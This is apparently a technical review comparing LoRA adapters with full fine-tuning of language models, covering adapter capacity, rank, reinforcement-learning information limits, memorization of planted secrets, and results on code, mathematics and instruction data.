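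Experiments by Thinking Machines supported this argument. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning, and worked over a wider range of learning rates. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They used Qwen3-8B for DeepMath, a larger and harder collection. With the best learning rate for each, models trained with LoRA at different ranks and with full fine-tuning improved almost identically. The models' answers also grew longer in the same way as they began to check their work and backtrack.

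Thinking Machines applies the one-bit claim only to policy gradients. A reinforcement learning method that also trains the model to predict what it will observe could learn much more from each episode.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that small adapters did well but large ones could fail. They trained with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. Qwen3-8B reached 79.3% with rank 1 and 73.1% with rank 64, but only 4.7% with rank 128. A shortage of capacity can't explain a failure that appears only in the larger adapters. They attribute it to unstable training under their settings, which they kept the same for every rank, whereas Thinking Machines chose a learning rate for each. Another compact type of adapter did better than rank 1, reaching 84.0%.

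On Llama-3.1-8B, no adapter in the same study got above 4%. Kazakov and Javat suspect that the amount of pretraining matters, since Qwen3 had more than twice as much as Llama. A compatible explanation follows from the one-bit argument. A model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no information from its rewards, however large its adapter is.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the adapter with a LoRA variant that shares a few trained numbers across all layers. Training just 13 numbers, or 208 bits, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. By the one-bit rule, the reinforcement learning run could have supplied up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four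 attempts each, three passes), so the improvement required only a tiny part of the available information.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. Another table in the paper supports this reading. It lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before this training, taken from an earlier study, so part of the improvement from 76% may come from matching the expected answer format. Format does not explain all of the improvement, because training 13 parameters on harder problems also raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and all the tests were in mathematics.

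### Secrets in the training data

These results show that small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning, but they don't show what the adapters contain. Tan, Du and Feng measured that directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. They trained the same rank-4 adapter, with 2.2 million weights, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by supervised training and by GRPO, using the same 2,000 prompts three times for each method.

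On three-digit addition, one of the tasks, supervised training and GRPO both raised the base model's accuracy from 77% to about 94%. To find out how much each adapter had stored about its particular training examples, the researchers measured how many more bits it saved on those answers than on unseen ones, then subtracted the gap they found in control adapters trained on other sums. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits, roughly three times as much as GRPO's 57. Both amounts are tiny for an adapter that could hold more than 4 million bits, so getting better at addition required almost no memory of individual sums.

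For the other task, the model had to read a field from a personnel record in the prompt. The researchers mixed in questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the model could get them right only by storing the answers. Supervised training and GRPO both reached 100% on the ordinary records. Supervised training also stored 92% of the bits in the missing answers when they were two digits long and 60% when they were eight, while GRPO stored none.

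GRPO learns only from answers the model happens to write. The model never guessed an eight-digit secret, so it was never rewarded for one. It did guess some two-digit secrets by chance. In 1,536 attempts at each two-digit secret planted 64 times, it was right between 0 and 10 times. The more often it guessed a secret correctly, the more probable that answer became, but even ten correct guesses shortened the secret's codelength by only about half a bit, and the codelength stayed above that of a uniform guess.

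Eliciting a skill raises the probability of answers that the model already produces some of the time, whereas storing a fact requires a high probability for an answer it would otherwise almost never produce. The boundary depends on how often the model guesses right. If a hospital chooses among four antibiotics, reinforcement learning could probably find and reinforce the right one. It would have little chance of finding a full entry of drug, dose and interval, but supervised training can show the model that entry directly. Even with the one-bit bound, GRPO can memorize answers that the model often gets right, which is how it stored 57 bits about its sums.

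The experiment used one small model and synthetic tasks. GRPO also had a learning rate one-tenth as high and a penalty for moving away from the base model, so the exact ratio between the methods could change with other settings. But no setting would help much with an eight-digit number that the model has about one chance in 90 million of guessing.

### Instruction tuning on a broad mixture

Most people who adapt a model use supervised examples, so they can't rely on the one-bit argument. Small adapters can still do well if the examples mostly teach the model how to use what it knows. Biderman and colleagues tested this on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 conversations, reasoning problems, science questions and code. They trained Llama-2-7B for up to six passes with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. These are the best scores from each method:

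| Method | Conversation (out of 10) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 6.00 | 50.4% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 5.94 | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.89 | 50.2% | 33.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.86 | 50.7% | 32.4% |

The base model scored 2.74 for conversation and 14.5% on the word problems, so every method improved it a lot. The differences in conversation scores are within the noise of a test with only 80 questions. Full fine-tuning was at or near its best after two passes, while most of the LoRA adapters needed four or more.

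A rank-16 adapter on a model of this size has about 40 million weights, which can store around 245 bits per training example at two bits per weight. Assuming one bit per token, the adapter could not have memorized responses that averaged much more than 245 tokens. It still matched full fine-tuning in conversation, so it evidently did not need to memorize them. On the mathematics word problems, however, rank 16 scored more than four points below full fine-tuning, and only rank 256 matched it.

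## Does learning a new domain need a high-rank change to the weights?

The rank-256 adapter that matched full fine-tuning on the word problems has 16 times as many weights as the rank-16 adapter and can change each weight matrix in 16 times as many directions. Either the extra weights (the capacity argument) or the extra directions (the rank argument) could explain why it matched full fine-tuning. If the rank argument is right, a low-rank adapter would fall short on a large new domain even if it had enough weights to store all the information.

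### Counting the directions in a matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each v is a direction in the input, u is the matching direction in the output, and the singular value σ is the strength of the connection between them. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The matrix's rank is the number of singular values above zero. A small example has singular values 4 and 2:

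$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first part depends only on the sum of the two input numbers, and the second only on their difference. The squared singular values are 16 and 4, so the first part accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of what researchers call the matrix's variance.

Suppose full fine-tuning adds [[3, 1], [1, 3]] to a 2×2 weight matrix. The closest change a rank-1 adapter can make is [[2, 2], [2, 2]]. For the input (1, 1), both changes add (4, 4) to the output. For the input (1, −1), full fine-tuning adds (2, −2) and the adapter adds nothing. A rank-r adapter likewise has no effect on any input at right angles to all r of its input directions.

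The rank limit applies to each matrix separately. Llama-2-7B has 224 large matrices in its layers, so a rank-16 adapter on all of them can change the weights in up to 16 directions per matrix, or 3,584 in total.

In LoRA, raising the rank also raises the number of trained parameters, but other designs can raise rank without adding parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 parameters. A 256 by 256 matrix has the same number, and its rank can be as high as 256. The two should hold roughly the same amount of information, so a difference in what they learn would be evidence about the effect of rank itself.

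### The change that full fine-tuning makes

Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Python code. At eight checkpoints, from 0.25 billion to 20 billion tokens, they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights and applied SVD to the difference. They then counted the fewest singular directions needed to explain 90% of its variance.

In one attention matrix 4,096 numbers wide, the count was more than 1,500. Across the model, the counts were 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks even at the first checkpoint, and they rose with more data. They were higher in MLP layers than in attention layers, and higher in the middle of the model than in its first and last layers. The researchers suggest that these high counts may explain some of LoRA's shortfall on the same data.

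They also point out that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces a similar spectrum of singular values, which is a problem for that reading. A square matrix of independent random numbers needs about half its directions to explain 90% of its variance, or about 2,100 for a width of 4,096. So we'd expect a count in the thousands if most of the change were noise.

Some of the change to the weights is probably noise, because each training step follows a gradient computed from a small sample of the text. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the steps, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient. So the useful part of the change could have a much lower rank than the whole.

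The timing also makes it doubtful that learning alone explains the high rank. The change to the weights already had a high rank after 0.25 billion tokens, when full fine-tuning was only about one point ahead of LoRA on programming problems.

Even if all of the change were useful, the task might not require a high rank. Full fine-tuning doesn't favour low-rank solutions, so it could miss one that works just as well. Biderman and colleagues accept this, and add that reconstructing the weights may take a higher rank than doing the task. They ran the analysis only for continued pretraining, so the result may not hold for instruction tuning. A more informative test would keep only the strongest 64 or 256 directions of the change and measure how well the model still writes code.

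### Raising the rank without adding weights

*MoRA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested rank more directly by replacing LoRA's two thin matrices with one square matrix that has the same number of weights. In one version, matched to a rank-8 adapter, the method sums the 4,096 inputs in 256 groups of 16, multiplies the 256 sums by the trained square matrix, and copies each result to 16 outputs. The grouping adds no trainable weights, and the user can merge the trained update into the model, as with LoRA.

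To test the learning of new knowledge, the team generated 10,000 pairs of random identifiers, each with 32 hexadecimal digits, and trained Llama-2-7B to produce the second identifier when given the first. Because the identifiers are random, pretrained knowledge can't help. The table shows the share of characters the model got right. Each batch had 1,000 pairs, so the model saw every pair once every ten steps.

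| Method | Step 300 | Step 500 | Step 700 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 42.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 54.2% |
| MoRA, same size as rank 8 | 10.1% | 15.7% | 87.4% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 9.9% | 70.6% | 100% | 100% |
| MoRA, same size as rank 256 | 41.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The higher-rank method learned faster at each size. Rank-256 LoRA learned every pair by step 700, while rank-8 LoRA was still improving at step 900. These results show a difference in speed, though Jiang and colleagues conclude that low rank restricts a model's capacity to store new information. The identifiers contain about 1.3 million bits, and a rank-8 adapter on this model has about 20 million weights and can store about 40 million bits, so none of the adapters was close to full.

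Rank may not explain all of the difference in speed, either. MoRA trains a single matrix that starts at zero and gets a useful gradient from the first step, whereas in LoRA, changes in A have little effect until B has grown. The two methods also used different learning rates, each chosen from three candidates. No one seems to have published a replication of the identifier test.

The team also ran continued pretraining on medical abstracts and on financial news. These are average scores on each domain's test tasks:

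| Method | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 56.4 | 69.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 52.3 | 64.0 |
| MoRA, same size as rank 8 | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 54.1 | 67.3 |
| MoRA, same size as rank 256 | 55.4 | 68.7 |

Most of MoRA's biomedical lead over LoRA comes from one task, sorting the sentences of medical abstracts by type, so the lead is weaker evidence than it looks that new domains need a high rank. On that task, MoRA scored 60.6 and LoRA 56.9 at the larger size (rank 256 for LoRA). On medical licensing questions, which depend much more on stored knowledge, MoRA scored 40.4 and LoRA 39.7 at that size. At the smaller size (rank 8 for LoRA), LoRA was slightly ahead, with 34.9 to MoRA's 34.7. Raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 256, which multiplies its trainable weights by 32, added almost five points on the same questions.

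In finance, most of MoRA's lead at the larger size comes from a numerical reasoning test, where it beat even full fine-tuning. The rank-256 LoRA runs may also have been at a disadvantage because their α was half the rank, whereas Biderman and colleagues got their best results with α at twice the rank.

Jiang and colleagues tried another way of raising the rank, called ReLoRA, which repeatedly merges the adapter into the model and starts a new one. The merged changes can add up to a much higher rank than any single adapter has. ReLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA in both domains at both sizes, scoring 57.9 in finance at rank 256 against LoRA's 67.3.

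MoRA showed its clearest benefit when the team trained models from scratch, with random frozen weights under the adapters. A model with 1.3 billion weights reached a perplexity of 25.3 with MoRA and 28.6 with LoRA of the same size. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better. A high rank may matter more when there is no pretrained model to build on, but that is a much more extreme case than learning a new domain.

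### A cleaner test, mostly on images

In *RandLoRA*, Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of rank from the effect of the number of trainable weights. Their method adds up many products of fixed random matrices and trains only scaling factors for them. With enough products, the correction to the weights has full rank. They could also restrict the rank without changing the number of trainable weights.

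The test used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and 22 image-classification datasets. Ordinary rank-32 LoRA averaged 83.7%. The random-matrix method scored 83.6% when restricted to rank 32, 85.3% at rank 384 and 86.0% at the full rank of 768. The random matrices gave no advantage at rank 32, so for this model the higher rank itself seems to have helped.

The benefit was much smaller for language models. Albert and colleagues trained three of them on 170,000 examples of commonsense reasoning, and the full-rank method beat LoRA of similar size by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. With 15,000 examples, the full-rank method was almost two points worse than LoRA on Llama-3-8B. Commonsense questions mostly rely on information a model learned before fine-tuning, so this comparison is weak evidence about learning new facts.

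### Unused rank

A high-rank adapter doesn't necessarily make a high-rank change. If one singular value is 4 and the other is 0.04, the matrix has rank 2 but behaves almost like a rank-1 matrix. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured this with the effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

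The effective rank equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same, and falls towards 1 as one of them dominates. It is 1.89 for singular values of 4 and 2, and 1.06 for 4 and 0.04.

One study trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of school mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa, with adapters on one MLP matrix in each layer. At rank 4, ordinary LoRA had an effective rank of 3.0, or 75% of the maximum. At rank 896, the highest possible for those matrices, its effective rank was 361, or 40% of the maximum.

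To spread the change more evenly, Sawada and Goyal added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\lambda \ln \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

The fraction is a variant of effective rank that the training program can calculate from A and B without an SVD, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares ordinary LoRA with LoRA at λ = 0.01. Perplexity on wiki text measures how well the model kept its general abilities. A model barely changed by training scored about 13.0.

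| Rank | Effective rank, without → with penalty | Perplexity on training data | Perplexity on wiki text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 → 4 | 6.10 → 6.09 | 13.6 → 13.6 |
| 128 | 74 → 127 | 4.61 → 4.61 | 14.2 → 13.9 |
| 256 | 145 → 251 | 4.45 → 4.47 | 14.7 → 14.1 |
| 512 | 265 → 474 | 4.38 → 4.31 | 15.5 → 14.5 |
| 896 | 361 → 668 | 4.77 → 4.38 | 19.6 → 15.3 |

For adapters of rank 128 to 512, the penalty raised the effective rank by 70 to 80%. It reduced forgetting but hardly changed how well the model fitted the training data. Adding weights did improve the fit. The rank-128 adapter with the penalty and the rank-256 adapter without it had similar effective ranks, 127 and 145, but the larger adapter reached a perplexity of 4.45, compared with 4.61 for the smaller one.

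At rank 896, the penalty improved both measures. Ordinary LoRA had fitted the data worse at this rank than at rank 512, which suggests a problem with training, since a larger adapter can represent everything a smaller one can. A version of LoRA that limits the size of the weight change gave almost the same improvement without the penalty (4.40 on the training data and 15.7 on wiki text). Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of a higher effective rank and a smaller weight change.

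Their comparison with other methods shows that a high rank alone achieves little. They included the method from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced to a single trained number shared by every layer. Because that number scales fixed random matrices, the change to the weights had an effective rank of 682. Training perplexity was 11.5, far worse than the 6.1 that rank-4 LoRA reached with an effective rank of 3 and about 550,000 trainable weights.

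### When LoRA has full rank

*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) compared LoRA with direct training of the same attention matrices, testing ranks up to four times the matrix width. LoRA still had a higher test loss when its rank equaled the width. At that rank the adapter can express any change to the matrix, so a shortage of directions doesn't seem to explain LoRA's shortfall. LoRA's changes were larger and concentrated in fewer directions than those from direct training.

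The form of the adapter seems to be part of the cause. In another experiment, the researchers kept the set of possible changes the same but varied how unevenly A stretched its inputs, and test loss rose as A became more uneven. However, the main comparison used only one learning rate, and Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. Better tuning might therefore narrow the gap.

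Rank can affect how fast and how well a model learns, but there is little evidence that learning a new domain inherently requires a high-rank change. Raising LoRA's rank still makes sense for a large corpus, mainly because it adds trainable weights. The case for full fine-tuning on such a corpus has to rest on capacity and on how well each method trains in practice.

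## How far did LoRA fall behind on billions of tokens of code and mathematics?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* is the main evidence on how the two methods train on a very large corpus. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA ended well behind full fine-tuning after continued pretraining on code and mathematics, but about level with it after instruction tuning. It is the only paper Thinking Machines cite when they write that researchers agree LoRA falls short in settings that resemble pretraining.

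### How the comparison worked

Every run started from Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. For continued pretraining, the team used Python code from GitHub (StarCoder-Python) and mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath). On each corpus, they trained one model by full fine-tuning and three with LoRA, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The LoRA adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices.

They measured scores at eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens. Near the end of training, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, normally falls to zero. A model stopped before this happens would be at a disadvantage, so for each point they went back to a saved checkpoint and reran the last fifth of the training with a falling rate.

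Instruction tuning used much smaller datasets, with between one and 16 passes through each. The programming set consists of questions and answers that GPT-4 had made progressively harder. GPT-3.5 produced the mathematics set, largely by rewriting problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH.

The team tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks that each describe a short Python function. The model wrote 50 solutions to each task, and its score is the share that passed every check. For mathematics, the team used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K.

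### Continued pretraining

| Test and method | 0.25 billion tokens | 1 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: LoRA, rank 16 | 14.3% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.2% |
| HumanEval: LoRA, rank 64 | 14.2% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 17.6% | 19.6% |
| HumanEval: LoRA, rank 256 | 14.4% | 14.3% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| HumanEval: full fine-tuning | 15.2% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 25.8% | 26.3% |
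| GSM8K: LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2% | 16.1% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 15.8% |
| GSM8K: LoRA, rank 64 | 16.3% | 15.0% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| GSM8K: LoRA, rank 256 | 16.2% | 14.0% | 19.3% | 19.6% | 20.2% |
| GSM8K: full fine-tuning | 15.5% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 23.8% | 29.3% |

On code, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning at 4 billion. On mathematics, its best score was 20.3%, at 16 billion tokens, still below the 22.4% that full fine-tuning had reached at 4 billion. Higher ranks did better on both tests once there was enough data. The rank-16 adapter finished only about one point above the base model's 14.5% on mathematics.

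Biderman and colleagues describe a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning that grows with more data, which is true for mathematics and for the rank-16 adapter on code. At higher ranks, the gap on code narrowed later in training. At rank 64 it fell from 8.2 points after 8 billion tokens to 6.7 at the end, and at rank 256 it fell from a peak of 5.9 points after 4 billion tokens to 3.9 at the end. Full fine-tuning gained very little after 8 billion tokens, while the rank-256 adapter was still improving. Nobody knows whether the adapter would have caught up if trained on more text.

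The final gap on code is also small, at 3.9 points, or six or seven tasks out of 164, and each row of the table comes from a single long training run. The consistent ordering by rank makes it unlikely that the gap is all chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The result on mathematics is much firmer because the final gap of 9.1 points is about 120 problems.

Limited capacity probably doesn't explain why LoRA fell behind early on. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million weights, so at 2 bits per weight it can hold roughly 1.3 billion bits. At 1 bit per token, it would fill up after about 1.3 billion tokens. But full fine-tuning was already 2.9 points ahead on code after 1 billion, and the adapter made nearly all of its progress after that. The gap therefore opened earlier than the estimate predicts, and LoRA kept learning for longer. The ordering by rank does fit the capacity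 argument, and a full adapter may not stop learning abruptly. In Thinking Machines' experiments on instruction data, small adapters began to learn less efficiently at a point that depended on rank, but they didn't hit a fixed floor.

### Instruction tuning

On the instruction sets, the largest adapter caught up.

| Method | HumanEval, four passes | HumanEval, best | GSM8K, four passes | GSM8K, best |
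|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0% | 49.7% | 64.2% | 64.2% |

Lower ranks were enough for mathematics but not for code. After four passes, rank 64 scored 62.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as rank 256, but only 41.7% on HumanEval. Rank 16 scored 58.0% on GSM8K and 35.8% on HumanEval.

Full fine-tuning learned the mathematics faster, reaching 64.1% after two passes, a score no adapter matched in 16 passes. The tie on code also depends on how the models are sampled. The scores above come from sampling with little randomness. When the team compared the four-pass models again with much more randomness, full fine-tuning was ahead of rank 256 with only a few attempts per task, but their scores converged with dozens of attempts.

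Both methods improved the model far more with these small datasets than with 20 billion tokens of raw text, which isn't surprising because their questions closely resemble the test.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that low ranks suffice for mathematics because English word problems are closer to the pretraining data than code is. This explanation fits the instruction-tuning results, but it is hard to reconcile with the continued pretraining results, where LoRA fell further behind on mathematics than on code.

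"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" recommends LoRA for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. It advises a rank of 256 on all the matrices, if memory allows, and the highest learning rate at which training stays stable.

Even on small datasets, though, a high-rank adapter does not always match full fine-tuning. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 2,700 customer conversations to follow multi-step procedures for insurance claims. Another model, acting as judge, scored task success at 4.47 for full fine-tuning and 2.10 for a rank-128 adapter. An adapter of that size is unlikely to have run out of capacity on so few conversations, so the cause is probably either the limit on rank itself or the way the adapter was trained.

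### Was LoRA trained well enough?

LoRA's settings made a large difference in Biderman and colleagues' experiments. In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, LoRA's best HumanEval score was 17.5% after continued pretraining and 40.7% after instruction tuning. Those adapters left out one of the three MLP matrices in each layer. For the second version, the team adapted that matrix too and set α to twice the rank, which two outside researchers had told them was important. The scores rose to 22.4% and 49.8%, while those for full fine-tuning stayed the same. The new settings thus removed more than half of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in continued pretraining on code, and all of it in instruction tuning.

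The learning rate may explain some of the remaining gap. The paper describes an exhaustive search over learning rates for each method, but it shows only the searches for instruction tuning. In those, LoRA's best rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, and no other rate the team tried came within 10% of LoRA's best score. In continued pretraining, the team used the same rate for both methods on code, and a rate four times as high for LoRA on mathematics.

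Thinking Machines later found much the same ratio across 14 models, with the best learning rate for LoRA about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The right multiple may be smaller for the rank-256 adapters, because their large α already enlarges each change to the model. For instruction tuning at that rank, Biderman and colleagues settled on twice the best full fine-tuning rate for code and five times for mathematics, so a LoRA rate equal to the full fine-tuning rate still looks low.

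This could explain why the rank-256 adapter started slowly on code and was still improving at 20 billion tokens. It explains the mathematics results less well, since there LoRA had the higher rate and had levelled off while full fine-tuning kept improving.

Batch size is another possible cause. Thinking Machines found that, in some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank doesn't help. Continued pretraining used batches of 192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or almost 800,000 tokens per update. Nobody has tested whether smaller batches would have helped LoRA here.

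### From skill to knowledge

Neither HumanEval nor GSM8K measures recall of new facts, so the scores don't show which method stored more of the facts in the training text, even though people often cite them as a reason to use full fine-tuning for new knowledge. A HumanEval prompt describes what the function has to do, and a GSM8K problem contains all the numbers. A model can improve on both by getting better at turning a description into code or a story into arithmetic. It could also memorize the names and arguments of thousands of obscure library functions and gain nothing on HumanEval, where most tasks need only basic Python.

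These results also fit poorly with the usual advice to use LoRA for skills and full fine-tuning for knowledge, because LoRA fell behind here on tests of skill. The two kinds of training differed in their data. One used 20 billion tokens of raw text, and the other used around a hundred million tokens of worked examples. Biderman and colleagues base their recommendation on that difference, and their results don't support going beyond it.

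It is still reasonable to extend the result to knowledge when the corpus is very large, since a shortage of capacity might hurt the storage of arbitrary facts even more than it hurts a skill. But new content alone doesn't justify extending it to a small corpus such as Hitachi's software manuals, which hold only about a thousandth as much text as the corpora on which LoRA fell behind.

*LLiMba* (2026), which describes adapting a three-billion-weight model to Sardinian, cites this result as the reason for choosing full fine-tuning for continued pretraining. However, a study of Python and mathematics in English offers only indirect evidence about learning a language, which takes both skill and a great deal of arbitrary vocabulary.

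The result also may not hold for other models. Llama-2-7B solved 14.5% of the GSM8K problems before further training, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, released a year later, starts at 76% or more. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may be smaller for a model that has already learned most of what a mathematical corpus can teach. Biderman and colleagues did not study how the comparison changes with model size.

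### Later runs with more text or higher ranks

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on billions of tokens of code or mathematics with a better learning rate for LoRA. The closest test at that scale used general web text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained models on 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives each possible answer equal weight.

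On questions about events after the cutoff, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.484 before training and 0.540 after full fine-tuning. LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256, so rank 256 achieved about nine-tenths of full fine-tuning's gain. On Google's Gemma-3-1B, LoRA at these ranks did about as well as full fine-tuning, though its best learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama-3.2-3B a second time, its score shifted by 0.015, more than the gap between full fine-tuning and rank 256.

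By the usual estimate, 6 billion tokens contain several times as many bits as a rank-256 adapter on a three-billion-weight model can hold. LoRA still nearly matched full fine-tuning, which suggests that answering the questions required only a small part of the information in the text. Two other results support this. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run. Full fine-tuning also raised Llama-3.2-3B's score by 0.049 on questions about pages published after the last of the training text, about as much as on events the text could have covered. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than stored facts about particular events, such as a better general sense of recent news. The study is good evidence that LoRA can keep up with full fine-tuning on several billion tokens of general text, but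 weaker evidence that it can store as many new facts.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) also compares the two methods on Llama-2-7B, but with Basque text. Full fine-tuning cut perplexity from 23.64 to 3.58, and LoRA cut it to 3.68. LoRA therefore achieved more than 98% of full fine-tuning's reduction in loss. On Basque tasks, full fine-tuning scored 28.9 and LoRA scored 28.0, but the base model already scored 27.4, so neither method improved the score much.

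Biderman and colleagues tested ranks only up to 256, and their results suggest that a higher rank would have done even better. *Scalable Multi-Domain Adaptation of Language Models using Modular Experts* (2024) reports a test on code with ranks from 8 to 2,048. Accuracy peaked at 76.5% at rank 32, stayed between 75.8% and 76.3% from rank 64 to 1,024, and fell to 66.6% at rank 2,048. The adapters were attached only to the attention matrices, where LoRA learns least, and the drop at rank 2,048 looks like a training failure. Still, the test shows that raising the rank is not enough by itself. It is still unknown how much of the gap on code and mathematics a well-trained adapter of rank 512 or 1,024 on all the matrices would close.

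## When does LoRA learn new material as well as full fine-tuning?

On instruction and reasoning data, LoRA can match full fine-tuning throughout training. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and found almost no difference from full fine-tuning at the higher ranks, as long as the adapters covered the right layers and the training was well tuned. But the models mostly learned how to respond and reason from this data. Other studies have tested how well LoRA teaches new facts, and their results are much less consistent.

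### Learning curves at different ranks

The team trained each model for one pass through the data, using Tulu3, a broad instruction-tuning mixture, and part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. They compared the models by loss rather than by test scores, which depend on the task and can be noisy. Loss is measured over every token and can show small differences between methods.

The experiments covered a range of learning rates for every LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning. The curve for each rank shows the lowest loss at each step across its learning rates, so one badly chosen rate can't raise it.

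The curves for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA nearly coincided, and both fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower ranks followed the same curve at first, then began improving more slowly at a point that depended on the rank. Thinking Machines attributes this slowdown to the adapter running out of capacity. The match was looser on a model with one billion weights, where high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other.

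These results provide little evidence about memorizing facts, because a model sees each example once in a single pass through the data, and arbitrary facts usually take many repetitions to learn. The supervised results also still need an independent check. Hugging Face published a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' work, but it reports results only for reinforcement learning.

### The conditions for a match

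To learn new material as well as full fine-tuning, LoRA has to cover the MLP layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers did clearly worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, even though it had slightly more weights (about 250 million versus 240 million). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further benefit. Thinking Machines saw the same pattern in a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. They suggest that the layers with the most weights most influence how a model changes early in fine-tuning, so an adapter that includes them starts out learning much like full fine-tuning.

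LoRA also needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. The best rate hardly depends on the rank: it changes by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. A good starting point is therefore ten times a rate that works well for full fine-tuning. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the team's preliminary evidence favours a factor of 15, because LoRA's matrix B starts at zero and the adapter learns slowly at first. Nobody has a good explanation for the factor of ten. One derivation predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and the team's α of 32.

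LoRA comes closer to matching full fine-tuning when batches are fairly small. In a test on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning throughout training when the batches were large. With 32 examples per batch, the gap was smaller and shrank over time. Raising the rank did not help, so the researchers attribute the gap to the way LoRA builds its correction from two matrices. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so keeping batches small sacrifices little when the batch size is a free choice.

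The last condition is that the adapter has enough capacity for the information to be learned. This condition is the hardest to check in advance, and Thinking Machines say they can't yet predict accurately when LoRA will fall behind.

### How tuning creates false gaps

A comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning can be misleading even when the ratio of their learning rates is right. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying prompts by safety, with rates fixed in advance at 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of ten to one. When the researchers later tried other rates, both methods did best at a quarter of the preset value. The preset rates had lowered LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 points but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so they exaggerated full fine-tuning's advantage by about 3.2 points.

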